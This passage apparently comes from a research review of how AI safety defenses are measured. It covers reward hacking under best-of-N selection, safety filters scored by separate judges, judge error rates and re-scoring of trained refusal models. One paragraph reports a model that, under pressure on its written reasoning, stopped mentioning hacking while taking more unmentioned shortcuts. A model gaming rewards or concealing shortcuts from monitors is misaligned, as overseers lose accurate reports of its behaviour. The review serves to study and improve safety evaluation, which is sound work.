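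That is very slow growth. If the formula continued to hold, a team that had gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need about 1.2 billion to gain as much again. For the smallest proxy, a formula using ln M fits almost as well, and under that formula the team would need 150 million. Either number is far more than a safety team could collect from people.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain, which depends on the smaller of the amount of optimization and the logarithm of the amount of data. Past a certain point, more search can't produce real improvement because the labels don't contain enough information to guide it. A classifier trained on few examples of a type of harm can therefore support only a short search on prompts of that type.

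### Finding the stopping point

If the outside score peaks, a developer would want to stop optimizing there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding that point. The researchers tested it on an existing dataset in which a small Pythia model had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, had scored them. They trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of AlpacaRM's comparisons, adding 25% label noise in half of the conditions to imitate disagreement among people.

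Each proxy then scored answers for three selection methods: best-of-N, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-N picks at random from the N answers but favors those with higher scores, and a setting λ controls how strongly. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers around a chosen average and returns the highest-scoring one.

In the runs where reward hacking appeared, AlpacaRM's score rose and then fell as best-of-N and best-of-Poisson drew more answers. Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak score and stayed there. In other runs, the proxy's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's from the start, and the best policy was not to select among answers at all. A developer watching only the proxy's score would have seen it rise in both cases.

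HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with both an in-loop score and a true-reward score. It replaces each in-loop score with the answer's rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) again be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The best N is where the average quality of the selected answer stops rising, which happens when

∫ Q(u) × (1 + N × ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

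The factor 1 + N × ln u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/N) and positive above. One more draw therefore moves weight from the lower ranks to the higher ones, and at the best N this shift no longer helps.

For example, let Q(u) = u − 0.5 × u^50. Quality rises with rank until about the top 6% of answers, then falls to 0.5 at the very top. A random answer has an average quality of 0.49. Best-of-N peaks at 0.83 when N = 11, which is the N that HedgeTune would choose. Quality then drops to 0.66 at N = 100 and 0.52 at N = 1,000, where nearly all of the benefit over a random answer is gone.

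The researchers suggest getting the true-reward scores, which the developer needs only once, from a language-model judge or a reward model that is expensive to run. For a safety defense, even this one use means the judge is no longer independent, because its scores were used to tune the defense it would later evaluate. A team that sets N with one judge should report the harm rate measured by another, preferably on new prompts.

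### A safety filter scored by an outside judge

Wachi and colleagues applied the two-score design to safety. They took 714 test prompts from three sets of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench) and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer each 256 times. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, accepting those it gave at least a 95% probability of being safe. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted answers, and the pipeline returned the highest-ranked one. The HarmBench classifier, which had no part in filtering or ranking, then judged that answer.

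With one draw, this pipeline is a plain filter-and-refuse defense, and HarmBench classified 9.1% of the answers it returned as unsafe. The measured harm rate would have been zero if Llama Guard 3 had scored the same answers at the same threshold. The 9.1% is therefore the closest available figure to a direct estimate of the harm missed when a filter is also used to evaluate its own output.

That percentage counts only accepted answers. On a separate set of 179 prompts, Llama Guard 3 accepted 83% of answers. If it accepted about as many on the test prompts, about 7.5% of all requests would have ended in an answer that HarmBench classified as unsafe, and 17% would have ended without an answer. Calculating how much harm the filter removed would also require knowing how many of the unfiltered answers were unsafe.

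As the number of draws increased to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose to 13.4%. The average Beaver reward also rose, while GPT-5 mini's combined rating of safety and helpfulness fell.

Such a pipeline can return an unsafe answer in two ways. Either all the accepted candidates are unsafe, or some are safe but an unsafe one gets the highest reward. The table shows these cases separately. In the last two rows, ShieldGemma replaces Llama Guard 3 as the classifier, with its threshold set to accept about the same share of answers.

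| Filter | Ranked by | Draws | Unsafe answers returned | No safe candidate | Unsafe one outranked a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | No ranking | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | No ranking | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

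Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. With one draw there is only one candidate, so every unsafe answer belongs in the "no safe candidate" column. With more draws, at least one safe answer is likely to pass the filter, so that column shrinks to 1.6%. But more draws also give the reward model more unsafe answers to select from, and with Beaver this outweighed the benefit.

In the ShieldGemma results at 256 draws, both safe and unsafe candidates were present in about 39% of the cases where the pipeline returned an answer. The pipeline returned an unsafe candidate in 35% of those mixed cases.

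Replacing the Beaver reward model with Skywork reversed the trend, even with the same candidates, filter decisions and HarmBench labels. The unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8% because Skywork gave its highest rewards to safe answers more often. This agrees with the theorems on safety hacking, in which the outcome depends on whether the safe or unsafe accepted answers have the heavier upper tail of rewards. With Skywork, the cautious sampling rule that Wachi and colleagues designed for bad reward models had an unsafe share of 8.7%, which was worse than ordinary best-of-N.

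These results make it hard to give a general rule about the number of draws. A developer could test Llama Guard 3 alone, find that 9.1% of accepted answers are unsafe, and still not know whether searching over 256 candidates would raise or lower that share. That depends on the reward model, which developers often choose for quality without testing how it ranks the filter's mistakes.

Part of the rise with Beaver may occur because different prompts get answered as the number of draws grows. With ShieldGemma, the pipeline returned nothing in 14% of cases at one draw but only 1% at 256. The extra answers come from prompts where the filter rejects most candidates, which are also the prompts where a resampling defense leaves the most harm. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyzes a similar effect for reward models, where the chance of accepting a bad answer to a difficult prompt grows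 as the system samples more candidates. Wachi and colleagues controlled for this by also choosing at random among the accepted answers. With Beaver, the unsafe share rose increasingly above the share under random choice, so the ranking itself contributed to the rise.

The evidence for a rise is weaker with ShieldGemma. The increase is 2.7 points, from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points respectively. Wachi and colleagues treat it as support for the pattern rather than a second measurement of its size.

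### When a safety classifier does the selecting

In the experiment by Wachi and colleagues, drawing more samples meant optimizing harder for the reward model's score, while Llama Guard 3's threshold stayed fixed. A defense such as TSA optimizes the safety classifier's score instead. Few published experiments increase that optimization in steps while recording a separate score. For example, Saglam and Kalogerias checked TIDE with a second toxicity classifier, but they compared only finished texts, not stages of the search.

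*Safety Game* (2025) comes closer. It uses Llama Guard 3 to choose among prepared answers to 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. One rule picks the answer that Llama Guard 3 rates safest. Another removes every answer whose unsafe score exceeds a threshold, then picks the most helpful of the rest. The researchers varied this threshold. Lowering it is another way to optimize harder for the classifier's score.

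The main failure the researchers describe was that the filter discarded safe answers, the opposite of safety hacking. Even at the strictest threshold, 0.1, the filter produced a safe selection for only 338 of the 440 prompts. The researchers' own method, which feeds the same Llama Guard 3 scores into an optimization with a limit on total risk, produced one for 419. For the prompts that made up the difference, the pool contained answers that people considered safe, but the filter discarded them because Llama Guard 3 had scored them above 0.1. A team that looked only at the in-loop score would count these discarded answers as prevented harm.

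A safety classifier can also do well on ordinary tests but choose poorly between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates this with four candidate answers whose average quality is 0.74 and whose best has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, selection is random and the chosen answer's quality averages 0.74. The judge's scores can still correlate well with quality across the whole dataset if they distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. Similarly, much of a safety classifier's accuracy could come from recognizing dangerous topics, which doesn't help a defense choose between two answers on the same topic.

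The most useful missing experiment could be run on existing answers. Wachi and colleagues already have Llama Guard 3 scores and HarmBench labels for the accepted answers among their 256 candidates per prompt. Ranking those answers by Llama Guard 3's safety score, instead of by Beaver, would show whether the unsafe share according to HarmBench falls steadily, levels off or starts to rise as N grows.

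Even that result would apply only to best-of-N. Gao and colleagues caution against using the distance d to compare optimization methods, because a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behavior. TSA's adjustments to the prompt's embeddings could be changes of this kind. We therefore can't use a curve measured for best-of-N to predict at what point a search like TSA's would start to go wrong.

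A similar divergence appeared during training, rather than test-time search, in a small run connected with the Google safety work that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during this training, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

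### The size of the gap depends on the outside judge

An outside score shows which direction a defense moves and the general shape of the curve, even when the outside judge makes mistakes. Those mistakes matter much more for the size of the gap. Wachi and colleagues say they don't treat HarmBench or GPT-5 mini as ground truth.

The identity relating measured and true harm rates shows how much the true rate depends on HarmBench's errors. Suppose HarmBench misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The 9.1% measured at one draw then corresponds to a true rate of 4.8%, and the 13.4% at 256 draws to 9.9%. If HarmBench instead misses 30% and wrongly flags 1%, the true rates are 11.7% and 18.0%. Harm rises with the number of draws in both cases, but the amount a self-scored filter hides differs by more than a factor of two.

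The measured rise reflects a real increase in unsafe answers only if HarmBench's error rates stay about the same as N grows. Suppose the true rate stayed at 4.8%, but Beaver gave higher scores to the kind of safe answer that HarmBench tends to flag. An increase in HarmBench's false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.5% would then produce the entire rise to 13.4%. The falling GPT-5 mini rating makes this less likely, since that judge probably has somewhat different faults. It doesn't rule it out, because the rating also penalizes answers that are safe but useless.

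The gold-model experiments are more clearly limited, because they measure only how badly the proxy copies the gold model under optimization pressure. The gold model labeled the proxy's training data, so using it to score a real defense would count as evaluator overlap. The experiments avoid this problem by defining the gold score as the truth. But if the gold model scores confident nonsense above a plain answer, the proxy can learn to do the same, and both scores will rise while people like the answers less. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

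The gap can therefore look too small when the two models share errors, or too large when the outside judge raises false alarms. Separating these effects requires people to read a sample of the answers, including some that both models accepted, because more draws, more prompts or a smoother curve won't distinguish them.

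## Re-scoring by judges outside the loop

Scoring a saved set of answers with another judge takes little work, because nobody has to run the defense again. Three papers from 2026 did this for their own safety results. They cover models made safer by training rather than test-time defenses, but their researchers also had to check whether the improvement depended on the judge. The first judge had a different role in each paper. It supplied the training reward in DACE and had no part in training in ADVSAFE. ShallowDefend trained one version of its model with a judge and another without.

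### DACE: the training judge and two others

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. An attacker rewrites harmful requests as jailbreaks, and a defender learns to refuse them. The defender earns part of its reward when Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team's classifier, classifies its answer as safe. Qwen3Guard also scores the main results. MAGIC, the strongest rival method, was trained on Qwen3Guard too.

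In an appendix, Yu and colleagues re-scored the same models with two other judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o (a general OpenAI model prompted to act as a judge). Neither judge was used in training or in choosing which version of the model to report. The table gives the share of answers each judge classified as harmful on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender.

| Judge | Before training | After MAGIC | After DACE |
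|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (training judge) | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

DACE removed 90% of the harm according to Qwen3Guard, 70% according to WildGuard and 61% according to GPT-4o. On another set of 337 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3Guard rated none of the answers harmful after training, while GPT-4o rated 17.8% of them harmful. Yu and colleagues write that a near-zero rate is "an artifact of being scored by the judge the model was trained against".

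One of their experiments casts doubt on that explanation. They repeated the training with WildGuard supplying the reward and Qwen3Guard as the outside judge. Qwen3Guard classified 7.4% of this model's answers as harmful, hardly more than the 6.8% for the model trained on Qwen3Guard itself. If training had mainly taught the defender to exploit Qwen3Guard's errors, the model trained on WildGuard should have scored much worse. Perhaps Qwen3Guard tends to pass the kind of answer that safety training produces, whichever judge supplies the reward. The two classifiers may also miss many of the same harmful answers. This was a single training run, and WildGuard's score for the model trained on WildGuard, which would help separate these explanations, is missing.

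Judges can also agree before a defense is applied and disagree afterward, so comparing them only on undefended answers can miss the problem. On 320 plain requests from HarmBench, Qwen3Guard labeled 25.0% of the undefended model's answers harmful and GPT-4o labeled 25.6% harmful. After DACE training, the two rates were 0.9% and 12.2%. Similar gaps appeared for MAGIC (1.9% and 13.4%) and a third method, Self-RedTeam (4.7% and 19.4%). Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from how the judges score very safe models, not from any one training method.

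GPT-4o's verdicts also depended on the evaluation procedure. Under the procedure used for the appendix, it rated 40.5% of the undefended answers to those 320 requests harmful, and 6.2% of the answers after DACE. This is an 85% reduction, compared with 52% under the other procedure. Identifying the evaluator therefore requires specifying the procedure as well as the judge model.

The ranking of the methods was more consistent across judges than the rates were. DACE beat MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons across six prompt sets, two judges and two models, but its lead often shrank. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3Guard flagged almost three times as many answers as harmful after MAGIC as after DACE, while GPT-4o's rates differed by half a percentage point, or about ten answers in 2,000, which is well within sampling error. Some of the 24 comparisons also deserve less weight. The WildGuard scores for the Llama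 baselines, which Yu and colleagues took from the MAGIC paper, are almost identical to the Qwen3Guard scores for the same models, so someone may have copied the wrong numbers.

### ShallowDefend: one reward with a judge and one without

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend against jailbreaks spread over several messages. Before each reply, their model writes what the user seems to want and then a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse". They trained it with two alternative rewards. The self-verified reward checks whether the decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or benign, so it needs no judge. The external reward is the HarmBench classifier's verdict on the reply.

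GPT-5 mini, which was not used in either reward, scored the main results. Ma and colleagues then scored the replies with five more judges: gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model), StrongREJECT (a scoring model built for jailbreak research), Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and the HarmBench classifier. Using these judges on five benchmarks gave 25 comparisons for Qwen3-8B. The version trained with the self-verified reward came first or second in all 25. The version trained with the external reward fell outside the top two in nine, so Ma and colleagues claim only for the self-verified reward that the results don't depend on the choice of judge.

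Ranks can make small leads look large. Averaged over the five judges, the self-verified version's lead over the strongest rival was 7.1 percentage points on the MultiBreak benchmark but only 2.6 on MHJ, a set of jailbreaks written by people.

Ma and colleagues describe all five judges as held out from training, but this is true only for the self-verified version. The external version was trained with the HarmBench classifier as its reward, so we can check whether that classifier favors it. On Qwen3-8B, the external version's average safety score was 2.5 points below the self-verified version's when scored by the HarmBench classifier, and 4.8 points below on average when scored by the other five judges, including GPT-5 mini. Training on the classifier may therefore have raised the external version's relative score from that classifier by about two points. On Llama 3.1-8B, the external version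 was ahead by 2.8 points with the HarmBench classifier and by 2.4 with the others, so it gained almost no advantage from being scored by the classifier it was trained on.

Together with the DACE experiment that swapped the training judge, this suggests that learning one judge's particular errors contributes little to the scores of trained models. General differences between judges affect those scores much more.

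### Why a gain must be re-scored at both ends

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ADVSAFE, which fine-tunes a reasoning model on 1,000 examples of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, explaining why a jailbreak is harmful and then refusing it. Llama Guard, which had no role in training, scored the results. The share of harmful answers to HarmBench's 400 requests fell from 79.75% to 14.25%.

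Shen and colleagues then audited the trained model's 400 answers with a second judge based on DeepSeek. This judge is less independent than the first, because a DeepSeek model wrote the training examples and the judge may share that model's criteria for a safe answer.

| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

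The judges agreed on 361 of the 400 answers (90.25%), largely because most of the answers were safe. A judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with Llama Guard on 338. Both judges called an answer unsafe in only 36 of the 75 cases where at least one did.

The audit also covered the 252 cases that Llama Guard had marked as changing from unsafe before training to safe afterwards. The DeepSeek judge rated the new answer safe in 246 of them, but confirmed the change from unsafe to safe in only 146. In the other 100, it had also rated the original answer safe, so by its standard there was no harm for the training to remove.

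Shen and colleagues had a second judge re-score both the old and the new answers. It confirmed 98% of the new answers as safe, but the confirmation rate for the change was 58%. Re-scoring only the new answers would have given a correct figure that didn't show how much the training had helped.

That 58% probably understates how much of the overall gain the second judge would confirm. Llama Guard's verdicts determined which pairs entered this part of the audit, so the 252 pairs include every case in which it wrongly flagged the original answer and then passed the new one, but leave out cases in which its errors hid an improvement. Scoring all 400 original answers with the DeepSeek judge would have given a fair second estimate. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the audit lists 62 answers that Llama Guard judged unsafe, while the main result implies 57.

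The identity that relates measured to true harm rates explains why the same judge should score both ends. With miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, it can be written as

measured harm rate = f + (1 − m − f) × true harm rate

If one judge scores the answers before and after the defense, and its error rates stay the same, the two f terms cancel:

measured drop = (1 − m − f) × true drop

If the scores before and after a defense come from different judges, the difference between the judges becomes part of the apparent gain. For example, subtracting WildGuard's 25.7% after DACE from Qwen3Guard's 70.1% before it gives a drop of 44 points, but the drop was more than 60 points when either judge provided both scores.

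Even when one judge scores every result, the evaluator still has to choose which judge to use. The following table shows how six judges scored Qwen3-8B's answers on CoSafe, a benchmark of 1,400 conversations, before and after ShallowDefend's self-verified training.

| Judge | Harmful before | Harmful after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 68.5% | 26.0% | 42.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.1% | 10.8% | 28.3 |
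| HarmBench classifier | 28.2% | 3.6% | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.4% | 0.7% | 16.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 6.9% | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.7 |

Scores improved under every judge, but the largest drop is almost 16 times the smallest. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing as harmful at the start, so it could hardly detect an improvement, even though its final score of zero looks like the best result in the table.

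### What carries over to test-time defenses

A trained model answers test prompts without access to the judge, so it can exploit only judge errors regular enough to learn during training. A test-time defense checks each new answer with the classifier, so it can also benefit from one-off errors. The judge-specific part of the gain, which seems small in DACE and ShallowDefend, could therefore be much larger in a defense such as TSA. DACE's training judge still flagged 6.8% of answers as harmful, compared with 0% for TSA.

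The problem of judges agreeing before a defense and disagreeing after it should carry over directly, because it depends on the answers and not on how the system produced them. The need to re-score the answers from both before and after the defense should carry over too.

Few test-time papers include such a check. The Qwen Team's test of CARE does, using two judges to score the answers with and without the defense. Yu and colleagues also reproduce results from the MAGIC paper for two test-time defenses, SmoothLLM and Self-Eval, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one automated attack, GCG, from 43.9% to 20.0%, but the success rate of another, AutoDAN, rose from 47.8% to 62.2%. With Self-Eval, the success rate of a third attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, rose from 75.0% to 89.1%. These were single runs in which each attack searched for new prompts, so some of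 the variation may be due to chance. Even so, scoring with an outside judge revealed that a defense might be making matters worse.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) steers models toward refusal, measures the result with Llama Guard 3, and checks that judge against human raters. Two raters labeled 300 answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Individual Llama Guard verdicts were available for 97 of these answers, and 92 matched the raters' consensus. In the other five cases, Llama Guard labeled the answer harmful but both raters considered it safe.

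In at least one comparison, the raters scored answers both with and without the defense. For the model Falcon-Mamba, under an attack that dictates how the answer begins, they rated all 20 undefended answers harmful and none of the 18 defended ones. With so few answers, the true rate of harmful answers after the defense could still be as high as 15%, but the improvement is far too large to be an effect of the judge.

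### How often outside judges are wrong

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Yang Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 answers from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. Three people had labeled each answer, and their majority vote served as the standard. One judge was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were small open language models, each given the same short instructions and asked for a yes-or-no verdict.

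The study reports precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. The published numbers imply that 270 of the 596 answers were harmful, so the last two columns of the table can be calculated.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
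| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 94% | 1% | 3% |

With no defense applied, the true harm rate was 45%, but a team that used Qwen2.5-3B as its outside judge would have reported 3% for the same answers.

Gao did not tune the instructions for the prompted judges, so better wording might have helped them. The classifier may also have had an advantage, since its developers built the test set to validate it. But *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found similar variation among prompted judges. On human-labeled answers from the StrongREJECT benchmark, a plainly prompted judge had F1 scores from 0.07 to 0.58, depending on which language model did the judging. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge scores 1.

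Larger models with explicit criteria can do much better. Wan and colleagues compared eight evaluators on 1,040 answers to jailbreak prompts, which one of the researchers had labeled by hand. GPT-4o, given written criteria and asked for a binary verdict, agreed best with the labels. Only 48 of the answers were harmful, and four of the other evaluators made these errors:

| Evaluator | Missed, out of 48 harmful | Falsely flagged, out of 992 harmless |
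|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 35 | 45 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 44% of the harmful answers here and flagged under 1% of the harmless ones. In Gao's test, those rates were 3% and 16%. The two tests used different labeling standards and different answers. Most of the classifier's misses on Llama 3's answers were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a published error rate will hold in a new evaluation.

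The safety-filter experiment by Wachi and colleagues illustrates the risk. The HarmBench classifier flagged as unsafe 9.1% of the answers that Llama Guard 3 had accepted. With a false-alarm rate of 16% and a miss rate of 3%, it would have flagged 16% of them if all were safe, and more if any were unsafe, so its error rates on those answers must have been different.

The errors of OpenAI's moderation service matter for TSA, which used the service both in the loop and as its evaluator. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the service flagged 58 answers, 45 of which the annotator considered harmless. Many of these were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The service also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 harmful answers it missed. If it made similar errors on TSA's test prompts, some of the harm that TSA appeared to remove was in harmless answers,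 and the evaluation missed some real harm. The proportions could be quite different, because harmful answers were rare in Wan and colleagues' study, which makes false alarms a larger share of all flags.

### How a defense changes what a judge has to read

Beyer and colleagues warn that defended answers may not resemble the ones a judge was trained on. This can happen even if the defense doesn't change the wording of any answer. A defense removes the harmful answers that its own classifier recognizes, which are probably also the easiest for other judges to recognize. The harmful answers that remain are therefore harder to judge.

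A defense may also change how the model writes. An answer that the system rolled back and rewrote might begin to comply and then turn vague, or bury a few usable instructions under warnings. Such mixtures are rare in the training data of a judge trained mostly on plain refusals and plain compliance. Style alone can also affect a judge's verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras and colleagues, 2025) among the works that found substantially higher miss rates after minor stylistic changes.

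*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests how well judges perform under changes of this kind. The researchers took 100 HarmBench requests and collected answers from four models under five kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 answers (6,442 elsewhere in the paper) for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful. They rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

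To compare attacks and models, the researchers drew a set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. The judges they tested, which included Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

That result comes from a set of answers that were very hard for other judges to classify, so it doesn't show that judges are close to guessing on all answers. To save effort, the researchers had people label only the answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals that most judges would have classified correctly. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the labeled answers (22%) were truly harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped.

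A test-time defense makes the opposite selection by keeping answers that a classifier has passed. The same difficulty could well arise there, but nobody labeled the answers that StrongREJECT passed, so the data can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers it missed or how many of those the other judges would have caught.

### A second judge can mislead in either direction

Take the resampling defense from the earlier calculation, which reduces true harm from 30% to 6.3%. Its classifier misses 15% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates. Before the defense, it measures

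0.85 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 29%

What it measures afterwards depends on which harmful answers it misses. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it still catches 85% of the harmful answers that remain:

0.85 × 6.3% + 0.05 × 93.7% = 10.1%

The second judge measures a drop of 18.9 points, but the true drop is 23.7, so a judge can be independent and still be inaccurate. The second judge's misses lower the measured starting rate, and its false alarms keep the measured final rate above zero even if every answer is safe.

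Now suppose that the second judge misses every harmful answer that the classifier misses, while its false alarms remain independent. All the harmful answers that survive the defense are ones the classifier missed, so the second judge catches none of them. It flags only harmless answers:

0.05 × 93.7% = 4.7%

The measured drop is now 24.3 points, slightly more than the true drop. The reading looks plausible because it isn't zero, but every answer counted in it is a false alarm. The measured drop would be correct if the second judge missed about 90% of the harmful answers that the classifier missed, but only because its false alarms and misses would happen to cancel out.

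Two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't show which. Machine translation metrics have the same problem. Human labels on a sample of answers can reveal the shared errors and help correct the scores.

The overstatement is small for resampling but much larger for a defense that steers toward the classifier's errors. In the earlier example of such a defense, half the harmful answers it tried passed the classifier, and 18.4% of the answers that reached users were harmful. The table compares the two defenses, assuming the independent judge's error rates stay the same.

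| | Before | After resampling | After steering toward errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 30% | 6.3% | 18.4% |
| In-loop classifier | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Second judge, independent errors | 29% | 10.1% | 19.7% |
| Second judge, shares every miss | 29% | 4.7% | 4.1% |

The judge whose errors are independent of the classifier's ranks the two defenses correctly. The judge that misses the same harmful answers as the classifier gives the steering defense the better score, even though that defense leaves almost three times as much harm. This judge sometimes flags harmless answers by mistake, so replacing a harmless answer with a harmful one that it misses reduces the number of answers it is expected to flag.

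## Comparisons with human ratings in three fields

Researchers in detoxification, machine translation and document retrieval have collected human ratings of outputs optimized for an automatic score. Such ratings can reveal errors that automatic judges share.

### Detoxification

Detoxification makes a language model less likely to write insults, slurs and threats. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried three methods on a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters:

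- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- They filtered answers at test time. A toxicity classifier built on BERT, an older language model, checked up to four continuations of each prompt. The system returned the first to score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
- They applied PPLM, which steers the model's internal representations with a small classifier that predicts toxicity.

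They chose a separate classifier for the test-time filter to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. They did use Perspective for the training data, because it most closely matched the target of the evaluation. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
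| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training filter (0.05) | 41% | 17% |
| Test-time filter | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Then 49 people rated whether continuations added to the toxicity of their prompts, covering 300 continuations per model with at least three ratings each. Average human ratings fell as Perspective scores fell, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, so the improvement was real.

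A smaller test on tweets allows a rough comparison of how much toxicity fell in human ratings and in Perspective's scores. The model continued tweets in African-American English and in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. With the strictest training filter, average human-rated toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for the first group and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the second. Perspective's average score for the worst of 25 continuations fell from 0.66 to 0.39 and from 0.58 to 0.34, a smaller relative drop in both groups. These results give no sign that Perspective's scores overstate the improvement, but they don't prove that the scores understate it, because the human ratings measure an average rather than a worst case, and each human figure comes from 100 continuations with a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04.

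The raters disagreed with Perspective mainly about the text that still scored high. Welbl and colleagues report in a blog post about the study that, among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed at around 0.85 whichever methods were used, while the average human rating dropped to near zero as the methods became stronger. Most of the remaining high scores were false alarms, some of which are explained by mentions of identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. The result for the strongest combination, which used all three methods, rests on only three continuations in the top range.

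Selection naturally produces this pattern, because the methods removed text that both Perspective and people consider toxic and left high-scoring text that Perspective gets wrong. These errors made the detoxified model look more toxic than it was. The concern with a defense such as TSA is the opposite error, in which harmful text gets a low score. The study provides little evidence about that error because Welbl and colleagues, to get enough high-scoring text, drew only about 105 of each model's 300 samples from the lowest quarter of the scale. If 1% of low-scoring continuations were toxic, the raters would have seen about one per model.

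It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from overlap. With the strict training filter, which used Perspective, the rank correlation between Perspective and the raters fell from 0.49 for the undefended model to 0.30, while the BERT classifier's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. This pattern is consistent with overlap. But when the BERT classifier did the filtering at test time, its own correlation rose slightly, to 0.62, and Perspective's fell to 0.35, which is the reverse of what overlap alone would predict.

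Google also retrained Perspective over these years without announcing every update, so the same text could get different scores at different times. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark behind the table above. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (a drop they give as 49%, though the counts imply 46%). When they rescored the saved outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method only a few months old, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Papers often copied rivals' scores from earlier publications, so a new method could seem better only because a newer version of Perspective had scored it. In HELM, a public comparison of 37 language models, rescoring moved one model from 35th place to 23rd.

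Perspective API will stop after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements on new text, including the main test of TIDE.

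### Translations chosen by a quality metric

Machine translation has many automatic metrics, which makes it easier to see what happens when a system uses one of them to select its output. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. The older metric chrF counts short character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference.

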